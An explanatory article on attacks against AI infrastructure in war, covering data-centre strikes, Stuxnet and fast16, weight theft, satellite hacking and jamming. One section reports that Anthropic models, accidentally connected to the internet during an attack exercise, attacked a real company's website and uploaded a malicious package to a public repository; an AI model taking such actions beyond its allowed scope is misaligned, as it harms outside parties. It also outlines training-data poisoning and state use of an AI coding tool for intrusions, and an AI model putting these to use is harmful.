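# Attacks on AI infrastructure in war: cyberattacks, satellite disruption, interference with training, and strikes on data centres

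## What AI runs on and why anyone would attack it

Attacks on AI infrastructure are hostile acts against the chips, data centres, power, cooling, networks, satellites, data and software that people use to build and run AI systems. States have long broken into enemy computers and jammed enemy radio links. AI infrastructure became a target in its own right as armed forces moved their data and analysis onto computers rented from companies such as Amazon and Microsoft, and some governments concluded that the most capable AI would bring a lasting military and economic lead. On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in the Gulf. *Clouds of war* (2026), a commentary from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), calls this the first documented case of a military operation deliberately targeting commercial data centres.

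### Building a model and running it

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude is a very large file of numbers, called model weights, which start out random. In a training run, computers feed the model text, images or other data, measure how wrong its predictions are, adjust the weights slightly, and repeat this for weeks or months. Running the finished model to answer requests is called inference. Training and inference both use compute, which means computing power and also the hardware that supplies it.

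Training and inference use hardware differently, so attacks affect them differently. A large training run links tens of thousands of chips or more, which exchange results every few seconds. Each chip has to wait for the others, so one failed chip or cable can stall the whole run. Engineers therefore save checkpoints (copies of the run so far) and restart from the latest one. For inference, one copy of a big model needs anything from a few chips to a few racks of them, and a company can run many copies in many cities. If one site goes offline, the others can take over its traffic, provided they have spare capacity.

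Either way, the list of things that have to work is long:

- **Chips.** Nvidia designs most of the specialised processors, and a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most of them. Buyers already compete for the output, so a destroyed stock is slow to replace.
- **Electricity.** The largest AI sites draw around a gigawatt, about what a large nuclear reactor produces. A big transformer can take more than a year to replace.
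- **Cooling.** Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat. If the pumps or chillers stop, the chips have to shut down within minutes.
- **Cables and satellite links.** Without them an undamaged data centre is useless to anyone outside it.
- **Data.** Copies are cheap, so data is hard to destroy for good. It is easier to tamper with.
- **Engineers.** Somebody has to notice the fault, find the spare part and restart the run.

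Most data centres were not designed for war. An ordinary cloud data centre rents computing to thousands of customers. *Cloud Computing and International Security* (Mantellassi and Persi Paoli, 2024) explains that this is cheap because one physical machine runs several virtual ones, and that the provider keeps each customer's data separate, so customers generally do not know about each other. The provider sells continuous service, so it typically divides a cloud region into availability zones, each made up of one or more data centres that should keep working when another zone fails.

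A site built for training, by contrast, usually has one main user, packs far more power into each rack, often cools its chips with liquid, and sits wherever electricity is plentiful, since training doesn't need to happen near customers. It can also get by with less backup power, because checkpoints limit how much work an outage can destroy.

The two types overlap in practice. Cloud companies install halls of AI chips inside ordinary cloud regions, and a cluster that trained a model in spring may be answering requests by autumn. An analyst can roughly estimate how much power a building uses from a satellite photograph of its substation and cooling plant, but can learn almost nothing from the photograph about who is using the building.

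### How armed forces came to rent their computing

Armed forces used to own their computers and still own many, but they now also rely on commercial providers. The main reason, according to Buzatu (2026) in *Bombing Clouds*, is that these providers can often offer better cloud services and models than governments could build as quickly. UNIDIR regards commercial providers as the only organisations currently able to handle computing on the scale that modern operations demand.

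The United States formalised this in December 2022, when the Pentagon awarded the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability contract to Google, Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon. The contract is worth up to $9 billion and, as Copp and O'Brien (2022) reported for the Associated Press, covers data from unclassified to top-secret. By the end of the 2025 fiscal year the armed services had ordered more than $3.9 billion of computing through it, according to Perez of the trade outlet MeriTalk, who adds that the Pentagon's IT agency still runs ten data centres of its own. In a single order, the Missile Defense Agency is paying Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, about $398 million for two and a half years of off-site cloud computing, according to OrangeSlices AI's *AWS awarded $398M Missile Defense Agency (MDA) Cloud Environment Off-Premise Segment 2* (2026). The article also notes that the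 Pentagon withholds details of such awards for up to 90 days for security reasons.

The data-analysis company Palantir builds the best-known American system of this kind, the Maven Smart System. Maven puts drone video, satellite images, radar and intercepted signals on one map. AI models mark possible targets, and an officer can compare the available weapons and order a strike from the same screen. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, credits Maven with helping US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran, ten times what was possible before. It also cites an exercise in which about 20 people using Maven matched a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff.

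*Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London, says AWS hosts Maven. CSIS names no host but says the system runs on classified networks. Both can be true, but together they do not show that Maven runs in a building that also serves banks and delivery apps, let alone one in the Gulf.

Ukraine's Delta began in 2016 as a volunteers' digital map of enemy positions. It now carries drone schedules, live video, secure messages and an AI tool. According to the defence ministry, the tool was detecting about 12,000 pieces of enemy equipment a week in 2024. Russian missiles could reach Ukraine's own computers, which gave it a stronger reason than cost to use the cloud. Kaluderovic (2026) writes in *The coming compute war in Ukraine* that more than ten petabytes (ten million gigabytes) of Ukrainian data had moved there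 by mid-2022. In February 2023 the government allowed the armed forces to put Delta in a cloud outside the country (The Kyiv Independent, *Ukraine to introduce Delta situational awareness system for military*, 2023).

It is unclear whether Delta moved abroad. CSIS's *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?* states that Delta's servers are in foreign countries. RUSI's *Cloud Capabilities and Obstacles to Adoption for NATO*, from 2025, describes hosting abroad as something Ukraine has permitted and might do. Neither paper names a country or a company.

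Israel's case is better documented, mostly because of leaks. After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, the war strained the Israeli military's own servers, and the military turned to outside suppliers. *Israel’s use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025) found, from internal company data, that by March 2024 the military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI technology had risen to nearly 200 times its level before the week of the attack, and that by July 2024 it was storing more than 13.6 petabytes on Microsoft's servers. Google and Amazon also supply the military under Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract from 2021.

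DutchNews.nl (2025) relayed a Guardian report that Microsoft data centres in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, with a smaller share in Ireland. Microsoft's president, Smith (2025), acknowledged in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the Israeli defence ministry had used storage in the Netherlands, but gave no quantity. He also announced that Microsoft had switched off certain services to a unit within the ministry, which shows that an army can lose rented computing without an attack.

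In November 2026 The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon servers, report claims* reported on another Guardian investigation, which traced 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians to an Amazon data centre near Tel Aviv. AWS responded that it had no "visibility" into what customers run in its cloud. If so, even AWS may be unable to tell which of its data centres is being used for military work on a given day. Outsiders know even less, because cloud providers do not publish lists of customers or the locations of their work, as RUSI points out, and the work can move between regions. RUSI thinks it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether the sites it hit in March were doing anything for the American or Israeli armed forces. No public evidence has since settled whether they were.

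### Four means of attack

An attacker can try to interrupt AI infrastructure, destroy it, corrupt what it produces, or steal from it. Each method described below offers a different mix of these options, and the methods partly overlap.

**Cyberattack** is the most versatile method. An intruder who gets into the right systems can shut down a service, wipe data, alter results or copy the model weights. The intruder may also be able to cause physical damage by reaching the equipment that controls power and cooling. Stealing the weights leaves the victim's own copy intact, but it gives the thief the product of months of computation without paying for it.

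**Satellite disruption** mostly interrupts service. A counterspace weapon is any means of disrupting, damaging or destroying satellites, their links or their ground stations, and most uses of such weapons destroy nothing. Jamming drowns out a radio signal. Spoofing imitates the signal with false content, so it can corrupt data as well as interrupt service. Kaluderovic gives figures for Ukraine, which relies on the Starlink satellite network near the front. A Starlink terminal can send roughly 10 to 30 megabits per second, and one high-definition drone video takes about 10, which leaves little spare capacity even in good conditions. Russian jammers can target the terminals on the ground without touching a satellite. Nobody at the front can then use the distant data centre, even though it is still running. One defence is to remove the need for a link. Some new Ukrainian interceptor drones lock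 onto their target with an onboard processor and then turn off their own radio.

**Interference with training** targets a model before it is finished. It can slow a training run by forcing repeated restarts, or damage the resulting model. Data poisoning means planting material in the training data so that the model learns something false or harmful. Silent data corruption occurs when hardware or software produces wrong results without raising an error. It happens by accident, but a saboteur might try to cause it. Some of these attacks require a cyber intrusion or an insider, but poisoning may require neither, because developers collect much of their data from public web pages.

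**Physical strikes** by drone, missile or bomb destroy infrastructure and interrupt whatever depends on it, but they cannot steal a model or subtly alter one. UNIDIR describes data centres as often the size of small cities, hard to hide and extremely costly to secure against such strikes. An attacker can also hit the power supply instead. By Kaluderovic's account, Russian strikes have destroyed about nine gigawatts of Ukraine's generating capacity, roughly half the pre-war total. That leaves less power for computing inside Ukraine and pushes more of the work to foreign clouds, which Ukrainians can reach only over links that Russia can attack.

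### Three motives

The oldest motive is to hinder an enemy in a current war by blinding its sensors or slowing its targeting. Another is to hurt an economy, since payments, logistics and government services run in the same clouds, and the data centres themselves cost billions. The third motive, to stop a rival from building a more powerful AI, underlies Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the 2025 thesis that rivals would sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance.

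One attack can have several motives. In the Iranian case, RUSI finds three plausible rationales: to harm the Gulf states and American technology companies, to affect or learn about military capabilities, and to disrupt daily life. The first and third are mainly about causing economic and psychological pain, and none of the three is about stopping a future AI.

The motives are still worth separating, because they lead to different targets. Take an imaginary country that runs its army's targeting software in a cloud region near the front and its banks in another region near the capital. Its leading AI company is training a new model at a remote site. An enemy launching an offensive at dawn would attack the first region, or just the links to it, and a six-hour outage might be enough. That enemy would gain nothing from attacking the training site, since the new model won't be ready for months.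 An enemy who wants to frighten investors would attack the region that hosts the banks. An enemy who fears the new model would gain little from attacking either cloud region, and a six-hour outage at the training site would achieve almost nothing, because the engineers would resume from a checkpoint. That enemy would have to wreck equipment that is slow to replace, corrupt the training run without anyone noticing, or attack repeatedly.

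### Deterrence, and whether any of this is new

A state can try to deter such attacks in two ways. Deterrence by denial means making an attack so unlikely to succeed that it is not worth attempting. Estonia has kept backups of government data and systems in Luxembourg since 2017, so an invader who seized every server in Tallinn would not erase the state's records. Deterrence by punishment means threatening to retaliate, so that even a successful attack would leave the attacker worse off. Punishment requires knowing who attacked, which is usually easier with a missile than with a corrupted training run. Keeping copies works well for data and fairly well for inference, but much less well for a training cluster, because hardly anyone can afford to keep a second one idle.

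There is a decent case that attacking AI infrastructure is an old kind of military action with new targets. UNIDIR notes that destroying military factories is far from novel, and Britain cut Germany's undersea telegraph cables at the start of the First World War. Even the third motive has a rough precedent in Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which was meant to prevent a weapon that did not yet exist.

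The case for calling these attacks new rests on how a data centre differs from a fixed, single-purpose target such as a munitions factory. The same machine may serve an army and a hospital, its use may change within hours, and it may be in a country that is not in the war. This makes it harder to judge when the law of armed conflict permits an attack. It also raises the prospect, which UNIDIR takes seriously, of a belligerent striking far outside the war zone to cut off its enemy's computing. A trained model, unlike a reactor, can also be copied onto a drive and carried out of the building. Perhaps these are differences of degree. Much depends on whether an attacker gains anything from hitting a data centre that it could not gain by bombing the nearest power station.

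## Cyber sabotage from Stuxnet to the AI companies

An intruder in a computer system can leave equipment running but make it work badly, which is harder to notice than bombing a power station to shut down a data centre. The best-known example is Stuxnet, malicious software that the United States and Israel built to sabotage Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Security researchers discovered it in 2010. It is the first well-documented case of software breaking machinery while the operators' screens showed normal readings.

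### Stuxnet

Natanz enriched uranium in thousands of centrifuges, cylinders that spin at supersonic speed to separate the form of uranium that reactors and bombs need. *The technopolitics of cybersecurity* (Aanonsen, 2025) recounts how the Bush administration came to attack them with software. Israel was pressing for an airstrike, diplomacy might fail, and President Bush reportedly told his staff that he needed a third option.

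The control computers at Natanz had no internet connection, so someone had to carry the software in. ProPublica, summarising a 2012 New York Times investigation, says an unwitting Iranian did so with a thumb drive. The journalist Kim Zetter, in Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*, says a Dutch mole did it in the autumn of 2007. Both could be true, since the attackers used more than one version of the software.

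Langner's *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2017), a technical study of the code, distinguishes two attacks. The earlier and much more complex one was meant to damage the centrifuges through excess pressure. The later one changed the speed of the rotors. According to *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010), the software pushed the rotors towards a speed at which they could fly apart for 15 minutes, restored normal operation, and waited about 27 days before slowing them down for 50 minutes. It also switched off the alarms, and according to Aanonsen, the staff's screens were showing sensor readings from weeks before. The managers concluded that the staff were making mistakes.

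The usual figure of 1,000 centrifuges destroyed by Stuxnet is inferred from international inspectors' counts. Albright and colleagues noticed that Iran had removed and replaced about that many in late 2009 or early 2010, from a plant that held 8,692 at its peak. They could not confirm that Natanz used the motor controllers that Stuxnet was written to attack, and they could not rule out that Iran had simply built a bad batch of centrifuges. Officials close to the inspectors put the normal failure rate at up to ten percent a year, or up to about 870 machines for a plant of that size. So Stuxnet seems to have caused roughly a year's worth of ordinary breakage in a few months. That is a lot, but engineers at Natanz were used to blaming such failures on the centrifuges themselves.

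Estimates of the delay range from two years to none. David Sanger, the New York Times reporter who uncovered much of the operation, said in WGBH's *Obama's Secret Wars Against America's Threats* (2012) that the American government's internal estimate was 18 months to two years. Some outside experts told him that Iran had recovered fairly quickly. In February 2011 Albright's institute concluded, as Dawn reported, that the attack had delayed the plant's expansion but not the build-up of enriched uranium. The Cato Institute, a Washington think tank, points out that the stockpile of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013. Barzashka (2013), the most sceptical, calls the evidence of any impact circumstantial in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* and thinks that Stuxnet may even have benefited Iran on balance.

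Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. The stockpile figures are hard to reconcile with a two-year delay in enrichment, but they don't rule out a delay in expanding the plant. The centrifuge losses may have mattered more for expansion than their number suggests. Albright's institute estimated, according to Iran Times, that Iran might have the materials for only 12,000 to 15,000 centrifuges of this type. Iran had already deployed 9,000 and lost about another 1,000 to routine breakage, so losing 1,000 more used up a substantial share of what was left.

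Iran fired people and took working centrifuges offline while it searched for the fault. One official told Sanger that the point of the sabotage was "to make them feel stupid". Sanger raises the possibility that Iran might have built better machines without this disruption, though nobody can know.

### Malware that corrupted calculations

Stuxnet broke machines, but fast16, malware from the same years, changed the results of scientific calculations. That makes it the closest known precedent for corrupting the training of an AI model.

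The security company SentinelOne published the first analysis of fast16 in April 2026. Its researcher Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade had come across the name in a leaked file from the US National Security Agency (NSA), in a list of software that the agency's hackers were to leave alone on a victim's machine. According to SentinelOne's *fast16* (2026), the program dates from 2005 and altered certain engineering software as the computer read it from disk, so that the software ran as usual but gave slightly wrong answers. It also spread to other machines on the same network, so that an engineer who repeated a calculation on one of them would get the same wrong answer.

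Symantec's *Fast16*, from May 2026, identified two of the targeted programs as LS-DYNA and AUTODYN, which engineers use to simulate car crashes and explosions. The malware interfered only in simulations of high-explosive detonations, and only once the simulated material passed a density of 30 grams per cubic centimetre. Uranium can reach that density only under the shock of an implosion bomb. Above that density, the malware lowered the calculated pressure, slightly at first and more as the density rose. In one variant the reduction grew steadily from nothing at 30 grams to 99% at 60 grams, so at 31 grams the pressure would have been about 3% too low. Albright told Zero Day that engineers would probably not have found a drop of 1 to 5% unusual.

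The effect on the engineers is less certain than some of the coverage suggests. In Zero Day's account, they would have believed that working designs were failing and wasted time trying to fix them. Symantec's researchers do not know how the users reacted, and they allow that the results might have shown false success, false failure or oddities that an expert would spot. They found code tailored to up to ten builds of the software, and the attackers seem to have added support for an older version after a newer one. The engineers may have noticed something odd, blamed the newer version and gone back to the older one, which the attackers then targeted too.

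Albright thinks Iran was the target, given the timing and the focus on uranium, though he cannot rule out North Korea or Syria. No government has accepted responsibility. SentinelOne's claim that fast16 predates Stuxnet by at least five years is true only if one counts from Stuxnet's discovery. Stuxnet's makers were already registering internet addresses for it in November 2005, so Zetter treats the two as contemporary and probably part of one campaign.

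The comparison with AI training is good up to a point. The developers of fast16 knew exactly which number mattered to their victims and in which direction to push it. A training run adjusts billions of weights, and nobody knows in advance what any of them should be, so it is harder for a saboteur to choose what to change and harder for engineers to notice the change. The obvious defence, repeating the computation on clean machines and comparing the results, is also much more expensive. A team can rerun a simulation, but few companies could afford to repeat a whole training run.

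### The OwenCloud wipe

Destroying data takes far less preparation. On 8 April 2024 the home page of OwenCloud, a Russian cloud service, displayed a message in which the Ukrainian hacking group Blackjack said it had destroyed the company's infrastructure and deleted its customers' data. The group called the company "a legitimate target" because it worked for the Russian defence ministry.

The Kyiv Independent's *Sources* (2024), which relies on unnamed officials in Ukraine's security service (the SBU), reports that the SBU's cyber department took part in the attack. According to the officials, the hackers wiped more than 300 terabytes from 400 virtual and 42 physical servers, including backup copies and the programs customers used to run their factories remotely. The officials claimed that more than 10,000 organisations linked to Russia's military industry kept data there, and named Gazprom,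 Lukoil and Rostelecom among the customers. They described the attack as retaliation for a January hack of Parkovyi, a Ukrainian data centre.

The newspaper could verify only the message on the home page. OwenCloud restored the page the next day, and its service then appeared to be running normally, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Ukrainian hackers claim takedown of Russian data center*. A working website does not prove that customers got their files back, but such a quick recovery is hard to explain if the hackers also wiped the backups, unless OwenCloud kept other copies elsewhere. Headlines about a destroyed data centre referred to deleted data, and nobody claimed to have damaged the building.

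### Stealing from AI companies

A company can rebuild a wiped server, but it cannot take back a stolen model, and the thief can keep using the weights as long as they are useful. Theft mainly helps a state that wants to catch up with a rival's AI, but it can also help a saboteur, because studying a copy makes the original system easier to tamper with.

RAND, an American research organisation, published what has become the usual way of grading protection against this. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo and colleagues listed 38 ways of getting at the weights and defined five security levels. Each level corresponds to the kind of attacker that a company's defences could probably stop:

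| Level | Attacker the defences should stop | Attacker's rough resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state hacking agencies in their standard operations | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million |
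| 5 | The most capable agencies in their top-priority operations | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The difference between level 4 and level 5 is largely how badly a government wants the weights. An agency with hundreds of targets may give up on a well-defended company, but it might keep trying if its government believed that the model would decide the balance of power. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach level 5, and that doing so would take new research and probably help from governments.

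In May 2025 Anthropic, a leading developer and the maker of Claude, began applying a stricter security standard to its strongest model. The standard is meant to stop criminal groups and most insiders, including employees of partner companies who have physical access to the machines but no permission to use the weights. It is not designed to stop sophisticated insiders or state hackers who single out Anthropic. The standard is closest to RAND's level 3.

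In October 2026, Cathedral, a security start-up, used AI agents to look for a way into Anthropic. The agents got into its business systems in under 12 hours through other companies' software, as Abdullahi (2026) reported in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*. The software handled administration and sales, according to Crónica Viva's *EEUU* (2026), a Peruvian report that draws on The Washington Post. The agents reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and messages on Slack, the company's internal chat, without getting near the model weights.

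Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had seen a limited set of internal information. It said that the weights, the source code and users' conversations with Claude were safe, that its monitoring had caught some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that Cathedral had exaggerated the national security implications. Cathedral may have done so, but a foreign intelligence service would still find a list of an AI company's employees, their pay and their complaints quite useful for recruiting one of them. Alex Stamos, the security chief at the AI company Cognition, called connecting outside applications to company systems an enormous problem for everyone.

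Anthropic had already had a security failure through a supplier. In the spring of 2026, the company restricted Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking skills, to selected partners under a programme called Project Glasswing. The Sociable, citing Bloomberg, reported that a small group from a private online forum got access on the day of the announcement, through a vendor with poor access controls. They did not use the model for hacking. They also did not need to copy any weights, because they could use the model through someone else's account.

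RAND puts insiders as high as level 3 because they already have access. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets for China's benefit. Ding had copied thousands of pages about Google's AI chips and the software that links them into a supercomputer. The documents would help a rival build its own training infrastructure, and would also help an attacker disrupt Google's.

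### AI agents that find and exploit flaws

Most of these attacks exploit software flaws, and finding a useful one used to take a skilled person weeks or months. AI agents have made the search much faster. In September 2025 Anthropic caught hackers using its coding tool against about 30 companies and government agencies, and judged that they were working for the Chinese state. It estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work. Only a few of the attempts succeeded, and the AI sometimes reported passwords that didn't work.

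The models of 2026 are considerably better at this. Anthropic ran Mythos Preview over more than 1,000 open-source projects that support much of the internet and much of Anthropic's own infrastructure. Anthropic's *Glasswing initial update* lists 23,019 suspected flaws, and the model rated 6,202 of them as serious. Reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of the serious ones and confirmed 90.6% of those.

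Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected early on in the institute's *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin* that the company had published neither false-positive rates nor a comparison with existing security tools. The update gives a false-positive rate of just under one in ten for the serious findings, but it doesn't show how many of the same flaws an older tool would have caught.

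Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting* reports that the internet company Cloudflare tested Mythos Preview on its own live systems and found that the model could combine several minor bugs into an attack that could compromise a system. This matters because engineers tend to leave minor bugs until they have fixed the serious ones.

The most direct evidence that such models can attack real targets came from an accident. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes tests in which Anthropic's models were supposed to attack a simulated network, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The models ran without the usual safeguards, and Claude had been told it was in a simulation. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs, and Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software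 package to a public repository that programmers use.

Defenders can use the same models, and in principle they should have the advantage because they can search their own code before anyone else does. But they also have to fix the flaws they find. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects and knew of fixes for 629, or about one in eight, though some reports were recent and it may not have known of every fix. Volunteers maintain many of these projects, and the hours they can spend on repairs have not grown with the number of flaws. After a flaw is fixed, each user of the software still has to install the fix.

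Deciding who gets access is another difficulty. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations first, and Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* objects that this let a private company decide which critical infrastructure was defended first. In June 2026 the company released a more widely available model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, which passes some cybersecurity requests to a weaker model, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic's Mythos rollout turns patch speed into a board test*. Such restrictions help only if other developers adopt them too. The same article cites a test in which six of eight leading models almost never refused requests to attack websites.

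AI also helps investigators work out what an attack did. Guerrero-Saade had a sample of fast16 from 2019 and spent years failing to decipher it before he and a colleague, Vitaly Kamluk, turned to AI. SentinelOne has since turned the investigation into a test of whether models can do the whole analysis on their own. If they can, saboteurs who count on staying hidden for 20 years may have to expect discovery much sooner.

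### How much a cyberattack can achieve

Stuxnet is a poor example of the view it made popular, that cyberattacks are cheap, deniable and therefore useful to weak states. *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (Lindsay, 2013) calls this view the Cyber Revolution thesis and describes it as influential but largely untested. Two of the world's most capable intelligence establishments spent years on the Stuxnet operation. According to ProPublica, the Americans built replicas of the Iranian plant in secret government laboratories, using old centrifuges that Libya had handed over in 2003. Vikram Thakur of Symantec told Zero Day that the expertise and effort behind fast16 were "massive". The OwenCloud hack was presumably much cheaper, but it may also have achieved much less.

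The political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer's general explanation, as Aanonsen summarises it, is that attackers want speed, intensity and control, but improving one tends to make the others worse. Stuxnet's makers chose control, preparing for years and keeping the damage low enough to pass for bad luck. They still lost control when the software spread beyond Natanz and crashed other people's computers, which led to its discovery. Jason Healey, another scholar of cyber conflict, accepts these trade-offs but thinks Maschmeyer underrates what states could do, because an attacker can hit many systems at once and keep coming back, so that small effects add up. Healey also suspects that past operations look mild because states had not yet been willing to take bigger risks.

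The evidence on whether cyber sabotage can work repeatedly is mixed. After the breakages at Natanz, Iran took steps that probably limited further damage. But when Stuxnet's code became public in 2010, President Obama considered ending the operation and then decided to speed it up. According to WGBH, a new version of the code brought down 1,000 centrifuges a week later, though the inspectors' data place the loss of about 1,000 centrifuges several months before Stuxnet was discovered. Exposure also left Iranian engineers with a lasting suspicion that any fault might be sabotage, a burden on Iran that required no further attack.

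Attackers can hide their role in cyber sabotage, but some choose to reveal it. Fast16's author is still unconfirmed after more than 20 years, while Blackjack claimed responsibility on its victim's home page. An attacker who wants to deter or punish has to let the victim know who did it, which gives up most of the benefit of secrecy.

How much the drawbacks matter depends on the attacker's motive. Russia's hack of the Viasat satellite network worked at the start of the 2022 invasion, but an army that needs an attack to work at a set moment will often find a missile more dependable. An attacker trying to slow a rival's programme has more time to let small hidden errors add up, and Stuxnet and fast16 were both attempts to do this. Zetter thinks they were meant to give negotiations more time, so even a delay of some months could be worthwhile if diplomats could use it.

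AI agents will probably make such operations faster and cheaper to prepare, because they shorten the search for a way into the target's systems. It is less clear that they help with the rest of the work. Stuxnet's makers needed centrifuges to practise on, and the makers of fast16 seem to have needed to keep track, over several years, of which software version their victims were running. Somebody who wanted to corrupt a training run undetected would need comparable knowledge of the cluster and of the developer's code, which is private and constantly changing.

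## Satellites as targets since 2022

Since 2022, Russia, Ukraine and Iran have all interfered with the satellite services that armies and their AI depend on, nearly always with radio transmitters or hacking. The *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* (2026), an annual survey by the American research group Secure World Foundation, covers 13 countries developing counterspace weapons and finds that only non-destructive weapons are being used in active wars. This finding can only apply to the satellites themselves, because Iran destroyed a satellite dish on the ground in Qatar in 2025.

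### What AI-assisted warfare takes from space

Targeting software such as Maven needs recent pictures to search, many of them from satellites. If it loses this supply, it becomes less useful gradually, as the pictures it already has age. A week-old picture of a bridge is still useful, but a picture of a mobile missile launcher may be out of date within an hour.

A government can also cut off the supply of satellite images without attacking a satellite. Less than two weeks into the 2026 Iran war, Vantor and Planet, two of the largest commercial suppliers, began limiting, delaying or withholding images of the region at the US government's request, according to The Washington Post's *Iran has hit far more U.S. military assets than reported* (2026). But Iran had other sources, and used commercial images obtained through China, and probably Russian ones, to target American bases, according to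 The Space Review's *The Iranian use of space operations during Epic Fury*. The United States put sanctions on three Chinese companies in response.

A satellite link carries a drone's video to its pilot or to a distant data centre, and carries commands back. If the link fails, which can happen suddenly, a pilot who steers by video can no longer see where the drone is going, though a drone with onboard targeting may still finish the attack.

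Each GPS satellite broadcasts the time from an atomic clock, and a receiver works out its position by comparing signals from at least four satellites. Radio waves travel about 300 metres in a millionth of a second, so tiny timing errors cause large position errors. A jammed receiver loses its position within seconds, but a drone can continue on motion sensors, whose error grows with every minute. Phone networks and data centres that take their time from GPS usually have backup clocks, which drift slowly enough to keep them running for hours or longer. A spoofed receiver may keep displaying a wrong position with no sign of failure.

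### The attack on Viasat

The most consequential known cyberattack on a satellite network came on 24 February 2022, as Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine began. It targeted KA-SAT, a broadband network that uses a single satellite to serve homes and businesses across Europe. The Ukrainian army and police also used it. The American company Viasat owned the satellite, and a subsidiary of the French operator Eutelsat ran the ground network.

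Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) reports that the attackers got in through a badly configured VPN appliance, a device that lets authorised staff reach a company's network from outside. They then moved to the part of the management network that controls customers' modems. Shortly after 03:00 UTC, modems in Ukraine began flooding the network with traffic, which made it hard for other modems to stay online. When engineers forced the offending modems off, others took their place.

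The attackers did more damage by sending ordinary management commands to a large number of modems at once, overwriting data that the modems needed to connect. From about 04:15, modems across much of Europe dropped off the network over some 45 minutes and did not return. Digital Watch's *Viasat shares details on KA-SAT satellite service cyberattack* adds that SentinelOne attributed the damage to a data-wiping program called AcidRain. That fits Viasat's account if the attackers used the management commands to run the program. Two independent investigations reached the same conclusion as Viasat about how the attackers got in, according to the magazine Aerospace America.

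Several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe lost service. The satellite was unharmed, and Viasat found no sign that the attackers had tampered with it. A manual factory reset could repair a modem, but replacing it was quicker for many customers. By the end of March, Viasat had shipped nearly 30,000 replacements.

The attack also affected systems well outside the war. The German manufacturer Enercon lost remote monitoring and control of about 5,800 wind turbines, with a combined capacity of 11 gigawatts, because the turbines used KA-SAT modems. They kept generating power automatically, but a technician had to visit any that developed a fault. There is no public evidence that the attackers intended to affect them.

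In May 2022 the European Union, Britain, the United States and other governments attributed the attack to Russia, but they did not publish the intelligence behind their conclusion. The public technical evidence is weaker. SentinelOne had only medium confidence that AcidRain resembled VPNFilter, malware that the FBI had tied to Russia. *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)*, a case file from CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia, records that Russia has repeatedly denied carrying out offensive cyber operations.

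Accounts differ on how much the attack helped the invasion. Victor Zhora, then a senior Ukrainian cybersecurity official, at first described a huge loss of communications. He later told Kim Zetter that the army had mainly used landlines, with the satellite service as a backup.

Hackers on both sides continued to attack the space sector. *The Counterspace Surge* (Samson and Brett, 2026), a summary of the Secure World Foundation's survey, counts 161 cyber operations in the war from February 2022 to March 2025, against 72 organisations in the sector. Some were clumsy, such as when a pro-Russian group wanted to punish the Finnish satellite company ICEYE for supplying Ukraine with radar images but gave its followers the address of a European Space Agency website.

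### Jamming

Jamming is the mildest way to interfere with a satellite service, and its effects end when the transmitter is switched off. It works because a signal's power falls with the square of the distance. The signal from a jammer 5 kilometres from a receiver arrives about 12,000 times stronger than one sent at the same power from a satellite 550 kilometres up. Starlink's terminals offset much of this advantage by receiving in a narrow beam pointed at the satellite and largely rejecting signals from other directions, so many people thought Starlink was nearly immune to jamming.

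Russia has worked for years on disrupting Starlink. Breaking Defense's *Counterspace capabilities advancing around the globe* (2025) mentions Kalinka, an anti-Starlink system that became public in December 2024. By July 2026 Russia was deploying another, Volna Kupol Garant, to protect its rear areas from Ukrainian drones that pilots control through Starlink. In Hunder's *Russia tries to jam Musk’s Starlink systems to counter Ukrainian drones* (2026), Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence ministry, said that each Volna Kupol Garant system could disrupt the link over about 20 square kilometres and that Ukraine had detected about ten.

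A circular area of 20 square kilometres is about 5 kilometres across. A drone flying at 160 kilometres an hour would cross it in two minutes. Such a jammer can protect a fuel depot or a headquarters, but covering 1,000 kilometres of front would take about 200 of them side by side.

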